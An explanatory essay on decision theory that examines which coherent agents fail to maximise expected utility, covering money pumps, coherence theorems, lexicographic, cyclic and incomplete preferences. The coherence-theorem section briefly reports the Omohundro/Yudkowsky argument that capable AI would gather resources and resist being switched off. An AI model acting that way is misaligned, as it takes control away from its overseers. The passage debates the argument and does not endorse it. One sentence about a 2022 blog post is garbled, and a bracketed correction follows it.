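# Coherent rational agents that do not maximise expected utility, and whether axioms could classify them

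## The four axioms, and what coherence could mean without them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. In its standard model, expected utility theory, an agent assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, and multiplies that number by the outcome's probability. It adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the largest sum. The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer in the 1720s. The modern theory rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Under this theorem, an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses exactly as if it were doing this calculation.

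Many philosophers and economists treat the four axioms as requirements of rationality. Others have described agents that violate one of them and seem no worse off. It remains open whether such agents can be rational, how many kinds there are, and whether any other set of axioms would cover them all.

### The theorem

The agent in the theorem chooses among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. A 20% chance of £1,000 and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is £100 for certain. The four conditions, or VNM axioms, are these:

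- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a week in Rome or a new bicycle, it has a ranking, even if the ranking is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For some probability of £10 (and otherwise nothing), the agent would swap the gamble evenly for a sure £5.
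- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it prefers a coin flip for an apple to a coin flip for a banana.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to real numbers, such that for any two lotteries L and M the agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

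Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x in lottery L. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much like a temperature scale.

The "only if" half matters most for what follows. An agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function. *Risk*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, gives an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would slightly rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a coin for it, because that is fair. The expected utility of the toss is the average of u(Abbie gets it) and u(Ben gets it), which can't be larger than both, so no u fits her preferences. She breaks the independence axiom. Since she prefers Ben to Abbie, replacing "Abbie" with "Ben" in half of the lottery should improve it, but that gives Ben the treat for certain,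 which she likes less than the toss.

The theorem has no bearing on whether the mother loses anything by this. It establishes that a list of conditions is equivalent to a formula, and it involves no trades, losses or advice. Anyone who thinks that breaking an axiom is a mistake needs a separate argument, and the usual one is the money pump.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with C. A trader offers it B in exchange for C and a penny. The agent prefers B and a penny is very little, so it pays. It pays a second penny to swap B for A and a third to swap A for C. It now has C again but is three pence poorer, and the trader can start over.

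As *Risk* points out, this money pump only works on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last. At the third offer it would swap A for C, so accepting the second offer means ending up with C, three pence down. It would rather stop at B. Accepting the first offer therefore means getting B for a penny, which it prefers to keeping C. It makes only that trade, and the pump fails.

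A trader can repair the money pump as follows. The agent now starts with A, and the trader tells it the whole procedure beforehand. The agent may first pay a penny to keep A for good. If it declines, it may take B for good. If it declines again, it chooses between A and C. The agent would choose C at the last step, so the second step is in effect a choice between B and C, and it would choose B. The first step is then in effect a choice between A less a penny and B, so the agent pays the penny. It could have kept A without paying by declining both offers and then choosing A.

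This second version is a money pump in the strict sense, meaning a sequence of offers that the agent foresees and that still leads it to pay for something it could have kept for free. Whether or not the loss is in money, the agent has followed a dominated plan: another available plan is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one.

### Four things "coherent" can mean

Calling the cyclic agent incoherent can mean that its preferences break the VNM axioms or that it follows dominated plans. People also use the word for dynamic inconsistency, when an agent fails to carry out its own plans. Some reserve "coherent" for an agent that endorses its own decision rule, meaning it would keep that rule if it could swap it for another.

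An agent can have some of these properties and lack others. An agent that values money by one utility function on Monday and a different one on Tuesday satisfies the axioms at every moment but abandons its plans overnight. The opposite case came up in the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay had claimed that an agent can break independence safely by predicting its own later choices and planning around them (sophisticated choice). The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that such an agent never departs from a plan but sometimes has to settle for a dominated one, which makes it a victim of a money pump on the usual definition. The author added a note conceding the point.

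Another reader of the essay brought up Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her on arrival. A hitchhiker who recalculates his expected utility at each moment won't pay once he is safe. The driver can tell, so she leaves without him. He satisfies the axioms, but he would have taken a different decision rule if someone had offered him one beforehand.

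Deriving one kind of coherence from another therefore takes extra premises. Peter Hammond's 1988 theorem, for instance, derives independence from dynamic consistency only by also assuming separability, the condition that the agent's choice at a later point depends only on what can still happen from there.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Writers on artificial intelligence have often conflated the different meanings of coherence. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility maximisation from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, developed the idea. They hold that nobody will be able to exploit a sufficiently capable AI system, and that an agent nobody can exploit maximises expected utility. People who accept this tend also to conclude, for instance, that such a system would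 gather resources and resist being switched off. LessWrong's index page *Coherence Arguments* lists many posts on the subject, including Rohin Shah's "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior" and Katja Grace's "Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior".

Thornley reviewed the candidate theorems in 2023 and argued that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated plans. The VNM, Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey theorems are representation theorems and don't address dominated plans. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete class theorem is about dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive. That leaves money-pump arguments, whose conclusions aren't theorems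 because they depend on assumptions about how the agent plans. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book of such arguments assumes completeness when defending the other three axioms. Thornley thinks its argument for completeness fails, because an agent with incomplete preferences can refuse anything worse than what it turned down earlier.

Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. Following Yudkowsky, they took a coherence theorem to be any result of the form "an agent that avoids this sort of self-inflicted loss has that sort of consistency", which they thought would surely include the VNM theorem. Thornley answered that, whichever sorts of loss and consistency one chooses, the resulting statement is either false or doesn't support the conclusion that people want to draw from it.

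Thornley seems right on the substance. The looser definition justifies the phrase "coherence theorem", but accepting it does not prove that an agent nobody can exploit maximises expected utility. The critics are right that related theorems exist, including Hammond's. Each has side conditions, however, and most of the agents worth studying reject at least one of them.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the argument into three premises: that an exploitability argument supports each axiom, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing it maximises expected utility would help predict its behaviour. The case for the second premise is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and exploitable systems are less competent. Bales objects to the first premise because nobody has an exploitability argument for continuity.

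The closest thing to a money pump against an agent that violates continuity works as follows. The agent ranks A over B over C, but always takes B for certain over a gamble on A that carries any risk of C, however small. Let A− be A less a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. Then it also prefers A− to a gamble that almost certainly gives A but has a tiny chance of C. So it will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That looks odd, but the agent gets something for its penny each time, so there is no guaranteed loss, and Bales calls it only "quasi-exploitation". He doubts that advanced AI must avoid it. On completeness, he differs from Thornley. Bales wants to model how advanced AI would behave, whereas he takes Thornley to be asking whether it will really decide by maximising expected utility. For modelling, Bales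 suspects that the money pump against incomplete preferences works. He concludes that the exploitation argument for expected utility fails as it stands, though a more careful version might succeed.

### Redescribing the outcomes

A defender of expected utility can easily answer Machina's example of the mother. She cares about fairness, so the outcomes should specify how the treat is allocated as well as who gets it. They are then "Abbie gets the treat by her mother's decision", "Abbie gets the treat by a fair toss", and the same two for Ben. If the fair-toss outcomes have higher utility, her preferences fit the theory.

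This is quite plausible as a description of the mother, but the same move can make any behaviour maximise utility. If each outcome includes the full menu from which the agent chose it, we can give utility 1 to whatever the agent actually picks from each menu and 0 to everything else. Even the cyclic agent then maximises utility. "C, having given up A" is a different outcome from "C, as held at the start", so the trader never brought the agent back to where it began.

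Including history in the outcomes also creates a technical problem, because the theorem needs preferences over every lottery on the outcomes. *Risk* gives the example of a lottery between "Abbie gets it by her mother's decision" and "Ben gets it by her mother's decision". This would be a chance process whose results did not come about by chance, which is a contradiction, and the mother can hardly have views on how it compares with other things. Many of the other lotteries become impossible in the same way. Either completeness or most of the other axioms then become implausible, and the theorem no longer has the premises it needs.

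The pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953 raises the question of how far an opponent of independence should let outcomes be redescribed. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a higher average and a 1% risk of nothing, but choose the higher average when both options are unlikely to pay out. Thornley's view is that this breaks no axiom if getting zero with bitter disappointment is a different outcome from getting zero. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that independence then becomes unfalsifiable and can't show any behaviour to be irrational. A reader suggested testing whether disappointment explains the pattern by giving the winnings to a good cause and never telling the chooser the result, so that nobody would be disappointed. Thornley liked the idea and knew of no study that had tried it.

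*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, a blog post of 2022, has what seems to me-free theory the cleanest way out.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, a blog post of 2022, has the cleanest way out."]

It proposes testing decision rules on a very simple agent that cares only about money. This agent is indifferent between any two worlds in which it is equally rich, and otherwise prefers the one in which it is richer. The lotteries are then well defined, the same outcome can occur at several points in a sequence of choices, and a rule that costs the agent money it could have kept is a bad rule for it. Philosophers already argue this way about Newcomb's problem, where they stipulate that the chooser wants only money. The outcomes could instead be lives saved, or who gets the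 treat, as long as somebody fixes them before looking at what the agent does.

### A false example: the agent that maximises growth

With outcomes fixed as amounts of wealth, one popular candidate for a coherent agent that does not maximise expected utility mostly fails to qualify. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, consider a gambler whose wealth each round rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. Starting from $100, the mean after a hundred rounds is about $13,150, because a few extremely lucky gamblers end up with huge sums, while the median is 52 cents.

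Ergodicity economics, the school of Peters and Adamou, recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth instead, and so declining this gamble. An agent that follows this rule maximises expected utility with u(w) = ln w, not expected money, and so satisfies all four axioms. If R is the factor by which one round multiplies wealth, then over many rounds the average of ln R converges, by the law of large numbers, to its expected value, which is the long-run growth rate. Picking the bet with the highest growth rate is therefore the same as picking the bet with the highest expected logarithm of wealth.

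An agent that moves between environments is a harder case. Peters and Adamou show that the matching utility function depends on how the size of random fluctuations varies with wealth. The function is logarithmic if fluctuations are proportional to wealth, linear if they stay the same size, and Cramer's square root if they grow with the square root of wealth. Peters and Adamou accept that the same person will therefore value the same gamble differently when the environment changes.

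Suppose a growth maximiser with $100 can take a bet with an even chance of winning $50 or losing $40. It declines if later stakes scale with its wealth but accepts if they stay at $50 and $40 for ever, even though the lottery over next-round wealth is the same in both cases.

*On The Independence Axiom* counts it as a violation of independence when an agent's ranking of two lotteries flips depending on whether the component they share is a multiplicative or an additive process. One critic replied that the agent has a single fixed aim, high log wealth at the end, and only its policy changes. The arithmetic supports much of this reply. Offered a single even-odds bet to win $50 or lose $40, an agent with log utility accepts if it has more than $200. Below that, it refuses while a risk-neutral agent accepts, but the risk-neutral agent is then taking a serious risk. If it starts with $100 and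 keeps betting, it has a one-in-eight chance of being wiped out by three straight losses. The essay's author insists that this difference between the agents is the whole point of the theory. Another commenter thinks the axiom at issue is completeness, because no single transformation suits both kinds of process.

Economists also disagree. Matthew Ford and John Kay, in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), hold that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory. Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, gives axioms for the growth maximiser that include completeness, transitivity and a form of independence. But his mixtures are portfolios containing shares of two wealth processes, whereas VNM mixtures are lotteries over which process the agent gets.

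That difference favours the completeness diagnosis. Peters and Adamou's basic criterion is to prefer the process that will be ahead with a probability approaching one. Suppose the choice is between a sure 4% annual growth in wealth and a single coin toss that gives 10% a year for ever on heads and no growth on tails. The coin process is ahead with probability one half, however long one waits, so the criterion doesn't rank the two. Independence is a condition on such mixtures, but Peters and Adamou's ergodicity condition excludes them from the start. Within one multiplicative environment, the growth maximiser is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Across environments, its theory is too unfinished to make it a clear exception to expected utility maximisation.

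### Why one problem is never enough

A result from statistics explains why so many candidates go the same way. The complete class theorem, due to Abraham Wald in the 1940s, concerns an agent that faces one decision problem without knowing the probabilities of the possible states of the world. Suppose the utilities are these:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 6 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
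| Hat | 2 | 6 |

If the agent may randomise, the hat is a poor choice. Tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing yields 3 on average in rain and 7 in the dry, which beats the hat in both. Every policy that is not beaten in this way is best for some probability of rain: the umbrella above one half, nothing below it, and any mixture of the two at exactly one half. Wald's theorem generalises this. With a finite number of states and suitable convexity, which randomising supplies, every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior (an assignment of probabilities to the states). Without randomising, the result can fail. The hat is then undominated, since neither of the other options beats it in both kinds of weather, but it is not best under any prior.

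So an observer who watches an agent solve one such problem sensibly can always describe it as an expected utility maximiser. Exceptions can only show up across several problems. For example, a cautious agent that maximises its worst-case expected payoff takes the umbrella in the problem above with probability 5/6. It gets 5 on average whatever the weather, and this choice is optimal only if the chance of rain is one half. If the same agent must choose between a bet that pays 1 in rain and a bet that pays 3 in the dry, it takes the rain bet with probability 3/4 and gets 0.75 on average either way. That choice is optimal only if the chance of rain is three quarters, so no single prior fits both choices.

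However, if both problems arrive on the same morning and their utilities are added, the cautious agent gets 5.75 in either weather. Taking the umbrella and betting on dry would have given it 6 in rain and 7 in the dry, so its two choices, each sensible alone, form a dominated plan. It can avoid the loss by planning both choices together, but then its joint plan maximises expected utility under some single prior.

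### What an example has to pass

A convincing exception to expected utility theory therefore has to meet four conditions:

1. The outcomes are fixed in advance, and they are the same in every problem.
2. No one utility function, together with one prior where the probabilities are unknown, reproduces the agent's choices across all the problems it might face.
3. The agent never follows a dominated plan in a sequence of choices that it foresees, including sequences that combine several problems.
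4. There is a reason for the behaviour that the agent could endorse after seeing where it leads. Otherwise an agent that picked at random among undominated plans might qualify.

Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin for a treat than simply give it to either child, shows why the third condition matters. If the outcomes are defined only by who gets the treat, no utility function fits her preferences, yet she has a good reason for them. But if the coin comes down for Abbie, she still ranks a toss above simply giving Abbie the treat, so she would pay a penny to toss again, even though she could have had one toss for free. She avoids this only if she takes the toss she has already made into account when deciding what to do next.

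## Agents with an absolute priority and agents with cyclic preferences

An agent can violate continuity without ever following a dominated plan. For example, an agent might always take the option with the higher chance of survival, and choose the one with more expected money, counting death as £0, only when those chances are exactly equal. It would refuse a million pounds if taking the money lowered its chance of survival from 99% to 98.999%.

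Let A be surviving with £1,000, B surviving with nothing, and C dying. The agent ranks A over B over C, so continuity requires some mixture of A and C that is exactly as good as B. But any mixture that includes a chance of C, even one in a million, is worse than B, because B guarantees survival. A on its own is better than B, so no probability of A makes the agent indifferent.

The agent satisfies the other three axioms. It ranks lotteries by chance of survival, and by expected money when those chances are equal, so its ranking is complete and transitive. Independence holds because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks their differences in survival chance and expected money by the same factor. Whether each difference is positive, negative or zero stays the same, so the ranking doesn't change.

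### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that any agent satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, ranks lotteries by an ordered list of utility functions, called a lexicographic utility. Such an agent prefers L to M when L has the higher expected value on the first function where the two differ. The list may be infinitely long, as the decision theorist Nakamura notes, but the agent above needs only two functions: u₁, which is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and u₂, which is the amount of money.

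Fishburn (1971) gave a simpler proof that shows where the levels come from. It sorts the gaps between better and worse lotteries into classes. Roughly, two gaps belong to the same class if a small enough chance of either is worth less than the other for certain. The gap between £0 and £1 and the gap between £0 and £1 million are in the same class, since the agent prefers a sure pound to a one-in-two-million chance of a million. The gap between life and death is in a higher class, because any chance of survival, however small, outweighs the pound. Each class gets its own utility function, and continuity means that there is only one class.

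*Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves that a generalised version of the result holds even if the agent also leaves some options unranked.

A single function can also describe the agent if survival is given infinite utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists several such proposals, which philosophers developed partly to deal with Pascal's argument that eternal life is worth any finite stake. Some let utilities be hyperreal or surreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. The agent then maximises expected utility in a larger number system. Paul Bartha instead measures how much better one option is than another relative to a third, worse option, and allows the ratio to be infinite. His theory has a representation theorem that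 uses the standard axioms without continuity. Whether the agent is an exception to expected utility theory therefore depends on whether utilities have to be real numbers, as they do in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

### How often the second priority matters

The main objection to such agents is that the second function would almost never affect a choice. Walking to the bank, leaving ten minutes later or having soup for lunch slightly changes one's chance of survival. If the agent estimates these chances precisely enough, two acts will hardly ever tie on survival, and money matters only when they do. The agent then behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that cares only about survival. It would also pay any sum to reduce its risk of death by one in a billion. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson calls this fanatic.

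A defender might let the agent ignore tiny differences in risk, say those below one in a million, but its preferences could then be cyclic. Suppose it can choose between no risk and no money, a risk of 0.6 in a million for £1, and a risk of 1.2 in a million for £2. It prefers the £1 option to the safe one because it ignores the difference in risk and takes the money. It prefers the £2 option to the £1 option for the same reason. But it prefers the safe option to the £2 option because that difference in risk is too large to ignore.

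Rounding every risk to the nearest millionth avoids cyclic preferences but violates independence. Suppose the agent turns down a lottery that offers more money but raises its risk from two to three in a million. If it has only a 10% chance of facing the lottery it chooses, and is otherwise safe but gets no money, the risks fall to 0.2 and 0.3 in a million. Both round to zero, so the agent now chooses the lottery with more money.

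The objection is therefore mostly right. The second function matters only when options really tie, for instance when the agent must pick one of two sealed envelopes and has no evidence that either is safer.

Even then, no finite record of its choices would distinguish the agent from an expected utility maximiser. Suppose that in every recorded choice, the chances of survival are either equal or differ by at least one in a million, and the expected payments differ by less than £1 million. An agent that values its survival at £1 trillion and maximises the expected total would make the same choices. It would value an extra one-in-a-million chance of surviving at £1 million, more than any difference in expected payment. A record with smaller differences in the chance of survival would need a value above £1 trillion, but some finite value would always fit. Only the infinite set of all the choices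 the agent might face rules out every finite value.

### What a money pump against continuity can show

A true money pump requires a sure loss, and this agent never takes one. Because it satisfies independence, the plan it ranks highest at the start remains its favourite at every later point, so it has no reason to change plans. That plan never includes paying for something the agent could have had for free, since the same plan without the payment offers the same chance of survival and more money.

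Critics can show only what Bales called quasi-exploitation, which falls short of full exploitation. The agent pays a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. *Money-Pump Arguments* adds the reverse case, the Lexi-Optimist Pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of something wonderful. The trader keeps the money and almost certainly never has to deliver. To conclude that the agent is irrational, Gustafsson needs the extra principle that a rational agent never pays a fixed amount for a prospect that is arbitrarily likely to leave it as it was, minus the payment. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps, and describes his case as "almost a money-pump argument".

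The extra principle comes close to assuming the conclusion. Someone who thinks that no sum of money is worth any loss of life will say that the agent got what it paid for, however small the chance was. The argument does show how strange an absolute priority is in practice, but that repeats the complaint about fanaticism.

### How preferences come to be cyclic

The agent that ignored tiny risks ended up with cyclic preferences by accident. Other rules produce them by design. Suppose an agent ranks four prizes a, b, c and d in that order, and always prefers the lottery that is more likely to yield the better prize when both are drawn independently. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give it three lotteries to compare:

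- P gives c for certain.
- Q gives a with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5.
- R gives b with probability 3/5 and d with probability 2/5.

P beats Q three times in five, because Q usually gives d. Q beats R whenever Q gives a, which happens with probability 10/25, while R beats Q only when R gives b and Q gives d, which happens with probability 9/25. R beats P three times in five. So the agent prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, although it ranks the prizes themselves in a consistent order. This is the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, and Brandl and Brandt cite a large experiment by Butler and Pogrebna (2018) that found significant evidence of people with such preferences.

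In 1982, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, proposed regret theory, which gives a psychological reason for cyclic preferences. An agent choosing between two acts compares, in each state, what it gets with what the other act would have given it, and large differences weigh more than proportionally. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and the regret or relief in each is the square of the difference.

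| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| G | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| H | £20 | £0 | £10 |

If the agent takes F over G, it gets £10 less in each of the first two states and £20 more in the third. Squaring these differences gives a total regret of 200 and a relief of 400, so it prefers F. In the same way, it prefers G to H and H to F. All three acts give an equal chance of £0, £10 and £20, so they are the same lottery. The cycle arises from how the payments line up across states.

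In general, the agent prefers act f to act g when

Σ π(s)·φ(f(s), g(s)) > 0,

where π(s) is the probability of state s, and φ(x, y) measures how glad the agent is to have x when it could have had y. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gave axioms for a version where the result in each state can itself be a lottery. In *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989), Fishburn derived the formula from Leonard Savage's axioms, which extend expected utility theory to unknown probabilities. He had to weaken only the axiom that preferences form an ordering and to add an explicit dominance condition.

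### A utility function for pairs

Peter Fishburn had already found the version for lotteries in 1982. His skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility replaces the score of each lottery with a number φ(p, q) for each pair, and the agent prefers p to q when that number is positive. "Skew-symmetric" means that φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so the agent prefers p to q exactly as strongly as it disprefers q to p. "Bilinear" means that the value for two lotteries is the average over their possible outcomes:

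φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)·q(b)·φ(a, b), summed over all outcomes a and b.

*Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) explains that ordinary expected utility is the special case of SSB utility where φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). Regret theory coincides with SSB utility when the lotteries are independent. F, G and H then tie, because φ(p, p) is always zero.

Suppose an agent's preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, with φ(A, B), φ(B, C) and φ(C, A) all equal to 1. Let m be the mixture that gives each option a probability of one third. Then φ(m, A) = ⅓(0 − 1 + 1) = 0, and the same holds against B and C. By bilinearity, m also ties with every mixture of the three, so the agent prefers none of these options to m. Only m has this property, because any other mixture gives unequal weights to A, B and C, and the agent then prefers at least one of the three to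 it.

If the preferences differ in strength, each option's share is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. Brandl and Brandt illustrate this with 100 delegates who must divide a national budget. The delegates prefer proposal A to B by a majority of 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The unbeaten compromise puts weight 1/6 on A, 1/6 on B, 2/3 on C, and none on a fourth proposal.

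An unbeaten mixture exists for any finite number of options. Suppose two players each name a lottery, and the first wins φ(p, q) from the second. The game is symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a lottery that never loses on average, whatever the other player names. Economists still rely on this result. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) uses it, along with SSB preferences, in the theory of assigning goods by lottery.

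The cyclic agent breaks independence as well as transitivity. It prefers A to B, but if we mix each half and half with C, the comparison is ¼(1 − 1 − 1) = −¼, so it prefers the mixture containing B.

### The axioms behind it

Fishburn's theorem needs three conditions. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* sets out his versions of continuity and convexity, and Brandl and Brandt prove the theorem with a slightly stronger form of symmetry than his:

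- Continuity: the same condition as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Convexity: if the agent prefers p to q and likes p at least as much as r, it prefers p to any mixture of q and r. The same holds with the preferences reversed, and if it is indifferent between p and each of the others, it is indifferent between p and their mixtures.
- Symmetry: suppose q is exactly as good as an even mixture of p and r. If the mixture λp + (1 − λ)r is as good as ½p + ½q, then λr + (1 − λ)p is as good as ½r + ½q.

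Convexity keeps part of independence, since it allows mixing on one side of a comparison while the other side stays fixed. Symmetry is harder to motivate, and Fishburn was unsure whether it was a testable hypothesis or more of a convention about what strength of preference means.

Adding transitivity to these axioms gives weighted utility, in which the agent divides each lottery's expected utility by an expected weight. Adding independence as well gives ordinary expected utility. These cyclic agents are therefore as well classified as any in decision theory. Brandl and Brandt also show that their choices needn't be erratic. Suppose mixtures are always available and the agent picks an unbeaten one. If it picks an option from a large menu, it also picks that option from any smaller version of the menu that still contains it. If it picks the same option from each of two menus, it also picks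 that option from the two combined.

### Replies to the money pump

None of this protects the agent from a trader who offers A, B and C one at a time. An agent with foresight escapes the simplest money pump, but Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) described one that works because the trader keeps making offers after a refusal. That pump assumes that the agent expects to choose rationally even after taking an irrational step. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) removed the assumption with a pump where, at every step, the move an agent with foresight would make ends the trading. The three-step pump where the agent pays a penny at the outset to keep A is of this kind.

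The agent could refuse that first payment because it would never pick "A less a penny" from a full list of what it might end up with. But it knows that if it refuses, it will take B, and it prefers A less a penny to B. Gustafsson also gives a pump that defeats this policy, starting from an equal mixture of A, B and C, which is the option SSB theory recommends.

The trader offers to leave the mixture alone for a penny. If the agent refuses, the trader will wait until the lottery has paid out and then offer to swap the prize for the one the agent prefers to it, for two pence. The agent knows that it will accept, so refusing now leads to an equal chance of A, B and C less two pence, while paying leads to the same chances less one penny. It therefore pays, though it could have kept the mixture for free by turning down every offer.

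This weakens Brandl and Brandt's reply to the money pump. They object that the pump presents the options in separate batches, and that an agent free to choose any mixture would pick the unbeaten one and never want to exchange it. That is true if the mixture is a budget, which stays divided, but a lottery eventually produces A, B or C, and the agent will want to exchange whichever it gets.

Fishburn replied that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world by keeping score in money. He has a point, since every option in a cycle is worse than some other, so ending up with something worse than an available alternative is hardly a sign of error. But A less a penny has a more specific defect. The agent prefers A to A less a penny, and whenever it prefers A less a penny to some other option, it prefers A to that option too. The agent can therefore recognise the loss by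 its own preferences, without assuming transitivity.

The remaining reply is that the agent can choose among whole plans. A post on LessWrong, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks why the agent can't look at the full tree of offers and pick a path through it. In the three-step pump, it could then plan to end up with A, B or C and pay nothing. But to carry out any of these plans, the agent must at some step turn down something it prefers to the plan's outcome. The debate over resolute choice is about whether this can be rational.

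Scholars disagree about whether cyclic preferences can be rational. Gustafsson thinks that they are irrational and that all these defences fail. Fishburn wrote in 1991 that he had long ago ceased to understand why transitivity should be a cornerstone of normative theory, and Paul Anand claimed in 2009 that economists and philosophers had dramatically re-evaluated the axiom. Brandl and Brandt call it a fallacy to equate transitivity with rationality. Most alternatives to expected utility theory still include transitivity. The cyclic agent seems to need some form of resolute choice to avoid dominated plans, whereas the agent that puts survival first avoids them without it.

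The cyclic agent is a much clearer exception to expected utility theory than the agent with an absolute priority. Three choices are enough to reveal it, because no utility function, even one with infinite values, can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. An agent can also have both features, for instance by putting survival first and having cyclic preferences among equally safe options. The money pump still works on such an agent, but only with trades that leave its chance of survival unchanged. *Nonstandard Nontransitive Utility on Mixture Sets* provides axioms that assume neither transitivity nor a continuity-type condition, and represents preferences by a function of pairs of options that may take values outside the real numbers.

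## An agent that leaves some options unranked

A graduate has to choose between a career as an accountant (A) and a career as a musician (B), and she prefers neither to the other. To test whether she is indifferent between them, we can lower the accountant's salary by a pound a year and call the result A−. If she is indifferent, she will prefer B to A−, because A− is worse than A and she considers A and B equally good. But she may well still have no preference between the two careers. She then has a preferential gap, meaning that she prefers A to A− but ranks neither of them against B.

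An agent whose preferences have gaps violates completeness, and no utility function can represent her preferences. Suppose she prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. A utility function would have to give A and B the same utility, and B and A− the same utility. A and A− would then have equal utility, even though she prefers A.

An agent always has to choose something, but it can choose arbitrarily, so its choice doesn't always reveal a preference. Completeness is therefore not trivial, though some people think it is. Offered A and B many times, an indifferent agent and an agent with a preferential gap between them might both take each option about half the time. If A is replaced with A−, a slightly worse version of A, the indifferent agent takes B every time, while the agent with the gap still takes either.

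In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2013), Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out that incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life. Orthodox decision theory nevertheless classifies people who have them as irrational and offers them no advice.

### Utility functions that have to agree

Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that some utility function still gives a higher expected value to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers. But that function also ranks the pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so it doesn't determine the agent's preferences.

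Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, solved this by using a set of utility functions, U. An agent that satisfies the other axioms finds L at least as good as M exactly when

Σ L(x)·u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)·u(x) for every u in U.

The agent prefers L to M if every function ranks L at least as high as M and at least one ranks L strictly higher. If some functions rank L higher and others rank M higher, the agent has a gap between L and M.

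Elliott Thornley gives an example in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, a 2023 LessWrong essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Careers score points for love of the work and for money, but the chooser has no exact exchange rate between the two. The example uses two utility functions, one that gives love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and one that reverses the weights.

| | Love | Money | Utility if money counts more | Utility if love counts more |
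|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accountant) | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A− (accountant, paid less) | 0 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| B (musician) | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Both functions rank A above A−, so the graduate prefers A. They rank A and B differently, and also A− and B, so she has a gap in each case. Adding functions with intermediate weights would not change her preferences, because any ranking these two functions share also holds for every function between them.

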